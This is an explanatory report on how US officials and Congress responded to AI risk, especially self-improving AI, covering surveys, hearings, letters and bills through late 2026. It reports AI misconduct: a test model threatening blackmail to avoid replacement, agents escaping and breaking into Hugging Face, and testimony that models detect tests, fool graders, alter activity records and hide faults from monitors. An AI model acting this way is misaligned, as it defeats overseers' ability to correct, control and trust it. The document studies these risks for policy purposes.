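The institute has sometimes overstated these results. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro 2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. But their median estimate was 33%, so most of them thought it less likely than not. The report's foreword says that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. That majority was 61% of the 56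 people who gave definite answers to both questions, or about 34 people, which is less than a third of the full sample. Nine of them chose the same range for the risk and for their limit.

The foreword also suggests that a sample of more than 100 helped to prevent bias, but sample size has no effect on who chooses to take part. Nearly a third of those invited responded, a far higher rate than in the survey of state legislators, but the invitations went to people the institute could reach through its networks. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may contain too many people who consider AI an important policy issue. The questionnaire took 30 to 50 minutes, which probably adds to that problem by discouraging people who are less interested in AI.

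The survey opened three weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and closed six days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, so the respondents' concern about losing control was not a reaction to the break-in.

Respondents were divided over whether to prioritize speed or safety in AI development, with 38% wanting a balance, 32% favoring safety and 29% favoring speed. They agreed more on how to reduce catastrophic risk, and 74% considered testing and evaluating models effective. They gave international coordination the lowest ratings. Among the 42 people who answered the cybersecurity questions, 93% wanted some regulatory standard for AI's cyber risks, but they were divided between federal rules, rules for each sector and a mix of the two. None was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that went beyond its intended scope in cyberspace.

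Respondents criticized their own institutions. When they named the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, 59% chose slow responses and 48% chose laws and regulations. One commented, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," and many wrote that the government lacks the expertise to check what AI companies tell it.

### Officials compared with the public

Very few questions asked of officials have the same wording as those asked of the public. Jacobson and colleagues took many of their questions from an earlier public survey but don't compare the two sets of answers. A few other questions are similar enough for a rough comparison.

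Few officials or members of the public want to leave AI to the companies. Only 8% of Republican state legislators favored self-regulation by industry, and in the AI Policy Institute's 2026 poll, 9% of Republican voters preferred no regulation to mandatory standards. A larger share of aides to Republicans, 23%, chose industry as the regulator. This may be partly because their question offered no middle position and, judging by the totals, no "not sure" option.

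Both groups also worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In the national security survey, 72% of respondents put misuse by adversaries among the three greatest threats, while 39% included gradually handing decisions over to AI. Quinnipiac's respondents ranked the dangers in the same order.

National security practitioners seem less cautious than voters about the pace of AI. About 8 in 10 voters in a Fox News poll preferred careful development to speed, while 32% of the practitioners leaned towards safety, or 70% if those who wanted a balance are included. The questions differ, since Fox offered no middle option. The practitioners also seem less worried about extinction from AI. Most put its probability below 1%, while 27% of voters in *The Argument*'s poll thought it was likely.

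Only 29% of the Republican legislators thought the risks of autonomous weapons outweighed the benefits, but three-quarters of Republican voters in the University of Maryland's 2025 survey supported a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. These views are compatible, because someone can value such weapons for the American military and still prefer that no country has them. The Maryland survey also took place more than three years later and presented arguments on both sides before asking for respondents' views. Among the national security practitioners, 61% supported arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons and 10% opposed them.

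Aides and the public both appear to want states to keep some role in regulating AI. In a YouGov survey for the Institute for Family Studies, Americans opposed adding pre-emption of state AI laws to the defence policy bill by three to one. Among aides, 37% wanted only federal regulation, more than double the 16% of voters who told the AI Policy Institute that states should not regulate AI at all. But many other voters might accept federal rules alone once Congress passed some.

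## Hearings, letters and statements in the US Congress

A few lawmakers from both parties asked about AI that builds its own successors well before the warnings of September 2026. They raised it at a House hearing in June 2025 and in letters to the Trump administration from May 2026, usually as one item on a longer list and sometimes as something America should achieve before China. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, dozens of members called for action on advanced AI, but the Republican leaders who control the schedule in both chambers planned no broad AI legislation before the midterm elections.

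### The hearing of June 25, 2025

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party studies competition with China. Its chairman, Rep. John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, opened the hearing by comparing AI to the space race. The witnesses were Jack Clark of Anthropic; Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center; and the defence strategist Thomas Mahnken. About 50 of the 1,763 numbered lines in the committee's transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), deal with automated AI R&D.

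Near the end of the hearing, Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, said that AI systems would soon be able to do their own research and write their own programming, sometimes in ways people can't control. He asked how the United States could "best harness" this ability while keeping it from China. Clark wanted intelligence agencies to find out whether Chinese systems could do AI research. He added that nobody would want an AI that "very occasionally tries to blackmail you" to design its successor. He was referring to an Anthropic test in which Claude Opus 4, working for a fictional company, read emails showing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs it threatened to reveal the affair. Clark stressed that this was an extreme experiment and that Anthropic had not seen such behavior in real use.

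Moran also asked for the red line that America could not let China cross. Beall's answer applied to any country. He said that an AGI-level system able to build its own successors was "the very clear red line in which the danger starts", and that the government had to get involved at that point with testing and evaluation. Moran agreed that this was "a critical red line" and immediately added that America had to win the race, but he did not say what should happen if an American company reached that line first.

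In *Open the pod bay doors, Congress*, an opinion piece for The Hill, Moran wrote that AI had begun to replace some of the work of technical staff at leading AI companies, and that this might be the most significant technological development since the internet.

Other members spoke about loss of control more generally. Rep. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, showed a clip from *The Matrix* and said of both American and Chinese AI that "it should not be released until we know it is safe". Rep. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could create "an independent AGI or ASI [artificial superintelligence] actor". She requested written answers because her time had run out. Rep. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about AI that behaves well for months and then changes. He said he was not sure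 he felt "a lot better" after Clark told him that an Anthropic team would need about a month to check one model for such hidden behavior.

The hearing quickly gained a reputation as a turning point. thezvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions* included a description of it as the most serious discussion of AGI that Congress had ever held. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* also reported a shift, citing among other evidence a remark by Rep. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, that the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". However, it noted that Congress seemed ready to bar states from regulating AI for a decade.

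In the full transcript, that remark looks less like a conversion to AI safety. Johnson then recalled Beall's warning that losing the race could trigger a global crisis, concluded that America had to win, and asked about the risks of putting data centers abroad. He later called safety and speed conflicting values. Clark disagreed, arguing that safer products sell better, as seat belts and airbags helped sell cars. Two days after the hearing, Moolenaar sent the Department of Commerce a framework for speeding up American AI development and keeping China from taking over the global market, according to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *The U.S. Must Win the AI Race* (2025).

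Rep. Ro Khanna's later change of position is easier to document. Khanna, a California Democrat, spoke directly after Moran at the hearing and asked about jobs and mandatory outside checks on high-risk uses of AI, but not about self-improvement. Clark thought it was too early for mandatory checks because nobody had yet agreed on the tests. Fifteen months after the hearing, Khanna was planning a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*).

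### Letters to the Trump administration

On May 13, 2026, five weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, 35 House members wrote to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Their letter (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026) is mainly about how the government and software companies should handle large numbers of security flaws discovered by AI. In the sixth of seven requests, the members asked for a way to monitor sudden jumps in AI capability. They wanted agencies to identify when models reach new thresholds in hacking, in help with weapons of mass destruction, or in AI research and development, including "successor model development".

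The signatories worried that AI able to develop its successors would make the theft of a model more damaging and leave government and industry less time to respond. They did not mention loss of control. They also wrote that agencies should be able to recognise important capabilities regardless of how fast one expects AI to advance, so sceptics of short timelines could sign. Nineteen of the 35 were Republicans and 16 were Democrats, close to the balance of the House. Most of the requests concerned cybersecurity, so a signature is weak evidence that a member had thought about self-improving AI.

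Sen. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to five senior officials on the same day and gave the subject much more weight. In the letter, published in full in *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026), he described AI that outperforms humans at making breakthroughs in AI as potentially the most meaningful threshold anyone had identified. Because such systems could improve rapidly and reinforce their own progress, he wrote, "America must reach this threshold before the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). He called it unresolved whether people could keep powerful AI under control, and asked how the government could gain the insight to test for loss of control and automated AI R&D.

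These two positions are hard to combine. If nobody can control the systems beyond the threshold, reaching it first makes the danger arrive sooner. Banks called the combination a "dual mandate" and did not say which half should take priority if they conflict. His rule for diplomacy suggests an answer. He proposed raising a policy with China only if America would want to adopt it alone, even knowing China might cheat. Reporting rules and better security could pass that test, but a pause on self-improving AI could not, at least for someone who thinks America must reach the threshold first.

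According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026), Banks urged the administration in June to consider that AI might become able to improve itself without human intervention, and to account for that risk in any voluntary federal testing. He supported President Trump's new order on AI and cybersecurity and saw it as a blueprint for dealing with other national security risks. The report appeared the day after Anthropic published its essay on self-improvement, but Banks had already raised the subject in his May letter.

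Banks' third letter, dated August 5, followed the break-in at Hugging Face and Anthropic's disclosure that its models had reached the systems of three outside organisations. He pointed out that both cases involved models the companies had not released (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026). Borrowing the term "undisclosed-models loophole" from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, he argued that oversight had to cover models still inside the labs. He asked when companies expect AI to speed up AI research substantially, and how the government could prepare for the risks of AI research agents working inside the labs.

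Other Republicans used similar language when introducing bills. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from the Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran, lists systems "accelerating their own development" among the reasons for making companies report incidents. Rep. Pat Harrigan of North Carolina said that people need to understand AI's role in building the next generation of AI before the technology outruns their ability to measure it, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. These members all asked for information or testing, which fits Jacobson and colleagues' finding that disclosure rules attract support from both parties more easily than formal regulation does.

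### The reaction to the warnings of September 2026

By September 11, three days after Coxon's resignation, dozens of members, mostly Democrats with a handful of Republicans, had called for urgent action, according to Solender (2026) in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. They had no common plan. Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bill he had written with Moran to require a "kill switch" for AI systems. Sen. Bernie Sanders said that he and Rep. Greg Casar would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Moran asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking" and said that AI needed to flourish.

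The House had little time to act on any of this, with four working days left before a six-week recess for the campaign. Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centers and gave no sign of planning anything broader. Many Democrats talked about what they would do in 2027 if they won a majority.

Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) and eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) reported what senior members said when Congress returned the following week.

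| Member | Position in mid-September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Speaker Mike Johnson (Republican) | Fears of extinction are overstated, and emergency rules would lose the race to China |
| Senate Majority Leader John Thune (Republican) | Working on an AI bill with Sen. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, but unsure it would gain traction |
| Senate Majority Whip John Barrasso (Republican) | No proposal is close to a vote |
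| Sen. Ted Cruz (Republican), chairman of the Commerce Committee | The committee may take up AI bills, if the parties can agree |
| Sen. Maria Cantwell (Democrat), her party's senior member on that committee | Wants strong federal standards and independent testing |
| Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer | Wants a classified briefing for all senators, and action by Congress if Trump does not act |
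| House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries | Congress must act urgently |
| Rep. Anna Paulina Luna (Republican) | Wants a special session on AI |
| Sen. Thom Tillis (Republican) | Rejects Trump's word "hoax", but wants industry to write the first rules |

Some of the disagreement was between leaders and other members of the same party. Luna wanted the emergency session that Johnson warned against. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch on September 15. President Trump had called the issue a "hoax" and written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. A Republican leader who scheduled a vote on new rules would therefore have had to oppose him.

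Some Democrats were unconvinced too. Speaking anonymously to Solender, the senior Democrat on one House committee said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually lose credibility. But the lawmaker accepted that Congress needed to understand AI better.

On September 16, seven Democrats and three Republicans in the House wrote to the chamber's leaders asking them to take up AI legislation immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). The members called the recent incidents "warning shots" and wrote that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills. If so, leaders could have scheduled votes on some of those bills without waiting for new ones, though the approved bills may not deal with self-improvement. Five of the ten had also signed the May letter.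 In total, 40 members, about 9% of the House, signed one or both letters.

Johnson's alternative was to meet with the industry, and he told reporters that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House. The Office of Rep. Casar published a letter asking Johnson to hold hearings instead, in which the chief executives of the largest AI companies would answer questions under oath alongside independent experts. Hearings would produce different evidence from a private meeting, because lying under oath to Congress is a crime, while outsiders cannot check promises that executives make in private. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers broadly more willing to regulate but did not expect a law to pass quickly.

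### The Senate hearing of September 30, 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo made the fullest case against automated AI R&D at a hearing of a Senate subcommittee chaired by Sen. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) contains his opening statement. Kokotajlo used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and resigned partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He now leads the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit.

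Kokotajlo told the senators that Anthropic and OpenAI plan to reach superintelligence by automating AI research. He put the chance that they will automate the whole research process by the end of 2028 at about 50%. He said that about a thousand AI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and that automated research would involve groups hundreds of times larger. People who now manage AI workers would become more like the board of a company staffed entirely by AI. They would depend on explanations written by the AI systems, while the work kept getting faster.

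He then argued that people are losing the ability to notice when something has gone wrong, for three reasons:

- AI models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good behavior in a test reveals less about behavior elsewhere.
- Researchers have been able to follow much of a model's reasoning by reading the text it writes while working on a problem, and this method is becoming less reliable.
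- Models are becoming better than people at hacking, and some have already tried to fool grading systems or alter records of what they did.

Hidden faults could then pass from one generation of AI to the next, as Favaro and Clark also warned. The Hugging Face case supports the claim that tests can miss faults, since the models involved had apparently scored reasonably well on alignment tests. It is not evidence that models would pass on their faults, because the incident did not involve models training other models.

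Kokotajlo recommended much more transparency, saying that the evaluation group METR could investigate only one of several incidents, with six days on OpenAI's premises. He also recommended moving computing power away from automating AI research. He said recent estimates suggest that both companies use about half of their computing power for AI R&D, and that cutting this to 10% would slow the race and free up capacity for customers and safety research.

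That proposal is attractive because it sets a number that an inspector could check, but it would need to define clearly which research counts, since safety research is also AI research and some experiments serve both safety and other research goals. A fixed share would also become less restrictive as companies grow. If a company's total computing power doubled every year, 10% of it would equal half of the original total after about two years and four months.

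Kokotajlo also offered a way to tell whether the lab leaders' call for a slowdown was sincere. If companies slow down, he said, measured progress towards automated research will fall below its earlier trend. The test works only if outsiders can see the trend, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence when METR assessed it in October. Slower progress could also mean that research had become harder.

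Paul Ohm and Chris Painter also testified, according to a viewer who commented on Kokotajlo's published statement. The viewer wrote that Hawley wanted AI companies to have clear legal liability for harm they cause, and that Kokotajlo considered liability necessary but not sufficient, because companies gain so much from being first and penalties come long after the harm. Earlier in September, Hawley had told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some informal testing and that he wanted a more formal process.

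### Committee jurisdiction and a select committee on AI

Leaders normally send a new bill to the committee responsible for its subject, and the bill rarely reaches a vote unless that committee's chair takes it up. AI affects national security, employment, energy and consumer protection, so several committees can claim an AI bill and none is responsible for the whole subject. Four senators formed the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group to complement the committees' work, and its 2024 roadmap describes AI as too broad to fall neatly under any single committee.

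Self-improving AI has come up in some unlikely committees. Moran raised it in a committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and Kokotajlo testified before the Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census. The main bipartisan bills also rely on different departments. Trahan and Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would give responsibility to Commerce; Hawley and Sen. Richard Blumenthal would give it to Energy; and Lieu and Moran would give new shutdown powers to Homeland Security. The sponsors may have good reasons, but each choice brings in a different set of committees. Jacobson and colleagues saw state legislators choose a favorable policy field in much the same way.

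Congress creates select committees for particular subjects, often to investigate them rather than to write laws. Sen. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI in September, and Lieu had privately suggested the idea to House Democratic leaders, Solender reported. Jeffries had not decided whether to create one if his party won the House. Most of Solender's sources thought the idea had wide support and a decent chance, although some members feared it would intrude on existing committees.

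*A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the Center for American Progress, proposes a committee with members from both chambers. The think tank, which is close to the Democratic Party, justifies the proposal by the danger of automated AI R&D in particular. With a joint committee, the House and Senate would not have to learn the same technical material separately, and companies and whistleblowers would have one place to bring information.

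A new panel would not remove the other obstacles. The ten members who wrote to House leaders were complaining about bills that had already passed committee, which only leaders can bring to the floor. If the new panel could not approve bills itself, its proposals would also go back to the committees that now disagree about who is in charge. A panel could also leave Congress with a few well-informed members and many others who had stopped trying to follow the subject. The anonymous Democrat who doubted Coxon supported a select committee because "it would be a waste" for their own staff to spend time learning about AI.

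### Loss of control, China, industry and present harms

The members who worry most about loss of control come from both parties and favor different policies. Sanders and Khanna want bans. Lieu, Moran and Hawley prefer a way to shut systems down or a testing program, and Banks wants the government to have better information. Lieu told CNN that if people can't turn off AI agents that go rogue, they might as well go to an island in the South Pacific and wait for the apocalypse. A shutdown requirement might not help if a system had concealed its faults, as Kokotajlo fears, because nobody would know to shut it down.

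The main argument against slowing down is the race with China, and members of both parties make it. Speaker Johnson, a Republican, made it most directly, in September. At the 2025 hearing, Rep. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, said that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the century's superpower, and he called for the urgency of the Manhattan Project. Mahnken warned that America could lose if it were to "take counsel of our fears" and slow its momentum. He suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about the risks, but he offered no evidence.

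Beall tried to separate the two concerns by describing two races. The first is with China for commercial and military advantage, and he wanted America to win it through faster adoption and tighter control of chips. The second is humanity's race against time to prepare for superintelligence, in which China losing control of its AI would endanger Americans too. On the second, he favored a narrow dialogue with Beijing, provided that each side could verify what the other did. The distinction is useful, but automated AI R&D is part of both races. It would improve American products and also bring superintelligence closer, so a government could not easily speed up one race and slow down the other. Beall's red line is at the same point that Banks thinks America must reach first.

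Members of both parties suspect the industry of self-interest, but they draw opposite conclusions. At the 2025 hearing, Rep. Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, asked Clark about possible conflicts of interest, noting that members of Anthropic's team had held influential roles in the Biden administration and at Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work. In September, Johnson responded to the lab leaders much as David Sacks had, saying that companies that want to slow down should do so without the government. Cantwell complained that her colleagues would let the industry do what it wants. Rep. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, took the companies' support for regulation at face value and thought it made the decision "so straightforward".

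Suspicion that companies want rules to keep out competitors is a good reason to examine a bill's details, but not to let the companies regulate themselves, since an untrustworthy company would presumably do that badly. Johnson's position is more consistent for someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated and new rules would mainly do harm.

Few members argue openly that Congress should deal with present harms before future ones, but many set their priorities that way. At the 2025 hearing, Rep. Shontel Brown, an Ohio Democrat, spent her time on displaced workers, and Khanna spent much of his on unemployment among young graduates. Before turning to rogue AI, Krishnamoorthi showed a therapy chatbot encouraging a teenager to get rid of his parents. The letter from Casar's office raised both the escaped models and job losses. For these Democrats, present harms are usually an additional reason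 to regulate. The data-center bill that Johnson scheduled in September also dealt with an immediate concern, one on which public opposition had grown sharply.

### Public statements and private beliefs

A statement shows what a member is willing to have on the record. It is weaker evidence of what the member believes, because staff draft most letters and many questions, and signing a letter takes little effort. The setting also affects what members bring up. Most of the members who asked questions at the 2025 hearing mentioned China, but the hearing was held by a committee on the Chinese Communist Party, so this doesn't prove that they saw AI mainly as a race.

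Members take a political risk when they go against their party, so Luna's call for a special session is better evidence of conviction than a Democrat's attack on Republican inaction two months before an election. Repeated statements are also stronger evidence. Banks wrote three letters between May and August, before the subject brought much public attention, and each specifically discussed self-improvement or AI research. Tillis contradicted Trump's "hoax" remark, but he was retiring and had less to lose. Other Republicans may privately agree with him, and the anonymous Democrat's doubts about Coxon suggest that there is private disagreement among Democrats too.

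*What Washington Says About AGI* uses language models to score the public statements of every member of Congress, and finds little difference between the parties. Unlike the surveys of officials, this approach doesn't depend on members answering a questionnaire, and it can cover all 535 of them at a cost that would be hard to match with human readers.

The scores share the weaknesses of the statements they are based on and have others of their own. A member who has said nothing about AGI may be indifferent, unsure or cautious, and a score can't show which. Members with large press offices produce more text for a model to find. A language model can also misclassify a staff-written phrase as a considered view, and information from its training about a famous senator can influence the score. To check for these errors, researchers would need to have people score a random sample of the same statements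 without seeing names or parties, then compare those scores with the model's.

Even if the parties differ little in how seriously their members take AGI, they could still differ greatly over what to do about it. Banks and Sanders both treat superintelligence as a real prospect, so both should score highly, but Banks wants America to reach self-improving AI first and Sanders wants to ban superintelligence. The letters give a similar impression. Republicans were 19 of the 35 members who asked the Trump administration to monitor AI capabilities, but only three of the ten who pressed House leaders to pass laws. With only ten names in the second group, the difference could be due to chance, though it matches the survey of state legislators, in which the parties were about equally concerned about AI but disagreed over formal regulation.

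## Federal bills on self-improving AI and superintelligence

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three bills that directly address automated AI R&D, but none had become law. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would measure AI's role in AI research, the SAFE AI Act would let a federal agency limit how fast that research advances, and the Human Control Over AI Act would ban self-improving models until safeguards exist. Other federal AI safety bills focus on testing models or controlling their release, which would affect automated AI R&D only indirectly.

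The proposals are at different stages. Sponsors may announce a bill with only a summary, publish a discussion draft to get comments on the wording, or formally introduce a bill, which then goes to a committee. A bill may stall even after a committee approves it. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

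### Measuring AI's share of the research

Reps. George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act in August 2026. The Office of Rep. George Whitesides describes three tasks for CAISI, the federal office that tests frontier models:

- **Track the trend:** monitor how well AI systems can research and develop later AI models on their own.
- **Request company figures:** under its testing agreements with developers, ask for their internal data on AI-driven development. This includes estimates of how much work AI completes without human review, and the methods behind those estimates.
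- **Test the models:** make sure that federal evaluations before a model's release directly test its ability to do AI R&D by itself.

The company figures and the federal test results could be checked against each other. If a model did badly in CAISI's test while its developer reported that AI was doing half the research, either the test was missing something or the company was exaggerating. CAISI would need to see how each company calculated its figure, because companies count differently. Anthropic's figure of 26% covers work that Claude led under supervision, and a company that counted every task involving AI could report a far higher share for the same activity.

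The bill's main weakness is enforcement. Its sponsors announced no penalties, and the testing agreements are voluntary, so a company could refuse a request or leave the agreement. Rep. Greg Casar and dozens of other lawmakers have already asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped models, and Casar complained that executives had failed to answer most of his questions, Common Dreams reported. But a disclosure measure is more likely to attract both parties, and a regulator needs to know how much automated research there is before it can set a sensible limit.

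### Testing models and blocking their release

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) is older than the other bills. Sens. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it on September 29, 2025, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. It would require developers of any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to join a Department of Energy testing program and to hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) on request. A developer that refused could not release the system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

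A bad test result, however, would not stop a release. The bill bars deployment only for developers that don't take part or don't provide what the department asks for, and it sets no score that a model must reach. The developer would receive a report on the risks. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The plan could include licences and would have to summarise what the tests showed about, among other things, "automated AI development capabilities". The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

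The same program would develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, an analysis by the MIRI Technical Governance Team, part of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, welcomes this as a sign that the sponsors take superintelligence seriously. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that meets three conditions:

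- It can work autonomously for long stretches towards broad goals.
- It can match or exceed human performance across most domains or tasks.
- It may be able to modify or enhance its own functions in ways that could plausibly escape human control.

Self-improvement is therefore part of the definition. The second condition is less demanding than those in other definitions, since an AI that only matched people in most fields would meet it. The bill defines loss of control even more broadly, to include any AI system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". A customer-service chatbot that discussed refunds against its operator's instructions would qualify. If the department counted such cases, the serious ones could be hard to find in its data.

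In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal urged congressional leaders to hold a vote on the bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act has two versions. Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original in July 2026, and *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925. The original also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but it counted operations from later substantial modifications to a model as well as from the first training run, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). A developer therefore could not avoid the rules by training a model to just below the threshold and then improving it.

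The original version imposed more duties on bigger companies. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that every developer above the computing threshold would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework, register with the government and undergo an annual independent audit. A further tier covered very large developers. The bill would also give the government an emergency authority and override state laws on three specific functions. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Obernolte argued that tying the rules to large investments would spare smaller innovators from red tape.

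Trahan later released a revised version, and two stronger proposals appeared at the start of December. Sen. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act. Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Rep. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared the three. Each would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how early the government gets involved and how much it can demand:

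- **The revised FRONTIER Act** sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to verify models. Trahan was still talking to Obernolte, who had not formally joined the new version.
- **The MONITOR Act** would require the government's approval before a company releases an advanced model. It also relies on independent organisations for the evaluations.
- **The SAFE AI Act** would put government evaluators inside AI companies and have them test models before the companies use them internally as well as before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

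Testing models before internal use would reach them before they start helping to build their successors, which approval before release would not. The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limits on what goes into developing frontier models. CAISI could also require specified levels of "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI R&D. Limiting how fast models improve partly avoids the problem of defining self-improvement, since the limit could apply whether people or AI systems did the work.

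The limits would be hard to design. Suppose that CAISI used METR's measure of the length of software tasks that models can complete, which has recently grown about eightfold a year, and allowed it to double only every seven months, or grow about 3.3-fold a year. A developer can't know exactly how capable a model will be until it has trained it, so a company could break the limit by accident, and CAISI would then have to decide whether the company could use the model. Computing power is easier to limit in advance, but a limit on computing power alone wouldn't account for better algorithms. If companies could only double their computing power each year but their algorithms became three times as efficient, the combined effect would still equal a sixfold increase in computing power.

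CAISI would also have a lot of discretion. The draft allows it to impose these limits but doesn't appear to require it to, so an administration that thought the danger was exaggerated could decline to impose them. A cautious regulator, on the other hand, could hold back useful research without Congress having voted on what pace is too fast.

Hashim and colleagues think the draft's biggest problem is delay. The commerce secretary would be able to issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, those measures would start in September 2028, six months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. If progress on METR's measure continued at its recent rate, models would by then be able to complete tasks about 23 times as long. CAISI would need some of the delay to hire evaluators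 and write standards, but Congress could start simple requirements, such as reporting, much sooner than complicated ones.

Bills that depend on testing can work only if good tests exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the severe-risk evaluations and outside audits in OpenAI's blueprint for federal legislation rely on methods that nobody has yet developed. In 2025, Clark told the House much the same thing about mandatory checks. An evaluator inside a company could help by watching how staff use a model, but would still need a standard for deciding whether the model is safe enough.

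Supporters of binding rules reply that voluntary measures have already fallen short. On September 16, a coalition organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Senate leaders for mandatory safety standards set by the government and for independent audits. The coalition included the consumer group Public Citizen and the more conservative Institute for Family Studies. The revised FRONTIER Act would not meet the coalition's request because it has no binding standards. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) makes a similar case for the SAFE AI Act, which would add civil penalties and the power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger.

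### Shutdown powers and guidelines for AI agents

The kill-switch bill by Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would give the Department of Homeland Security new powers to shut down AI systems. On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* on a bill that would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models. This is probably the Lieu–Moran bill, since both are House bills with the same purpose. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned a separate Senate bill in September.

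A shutdown power deals with accidents after they begin. It would not slow automated research that appeared to be going well, even if people understood each successor less than the one before. It also depends on somebody noticing the problem in time. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had broken out. A shutdown power would work better alongside a duty to monitor models and report incidents.

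Reps. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on September 3. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, to publish guidelines on deploying AI agents safely. Common Dreams notes that the guidelines would be voluntary. They could help a business that has no AI safety staff, but they would do little to restrain a frontier lab that thinks its own methods are better.

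### Proposals to ban self-improving AI and superintelligence

Rep. Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would prohibit models that recursively improve themselves or that, without human direction, alter their main goals or the mechanisms that contain them and shut them down. Both prohibitions would stay in force until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. Khanna announced the bill in late September and shared a summary with CNBC, as Stan reported.

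The agency would license the training and deployment of models, and independent auditors inside every frontier lab would report directly to it. Employees who disabled safeguards, kill switches or activity logs would face criminal penalties, as would anyone who knowingly deployed an unauthorised system. Companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing models. Khanna drew on conversations with AI safety nonprofits, including METR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

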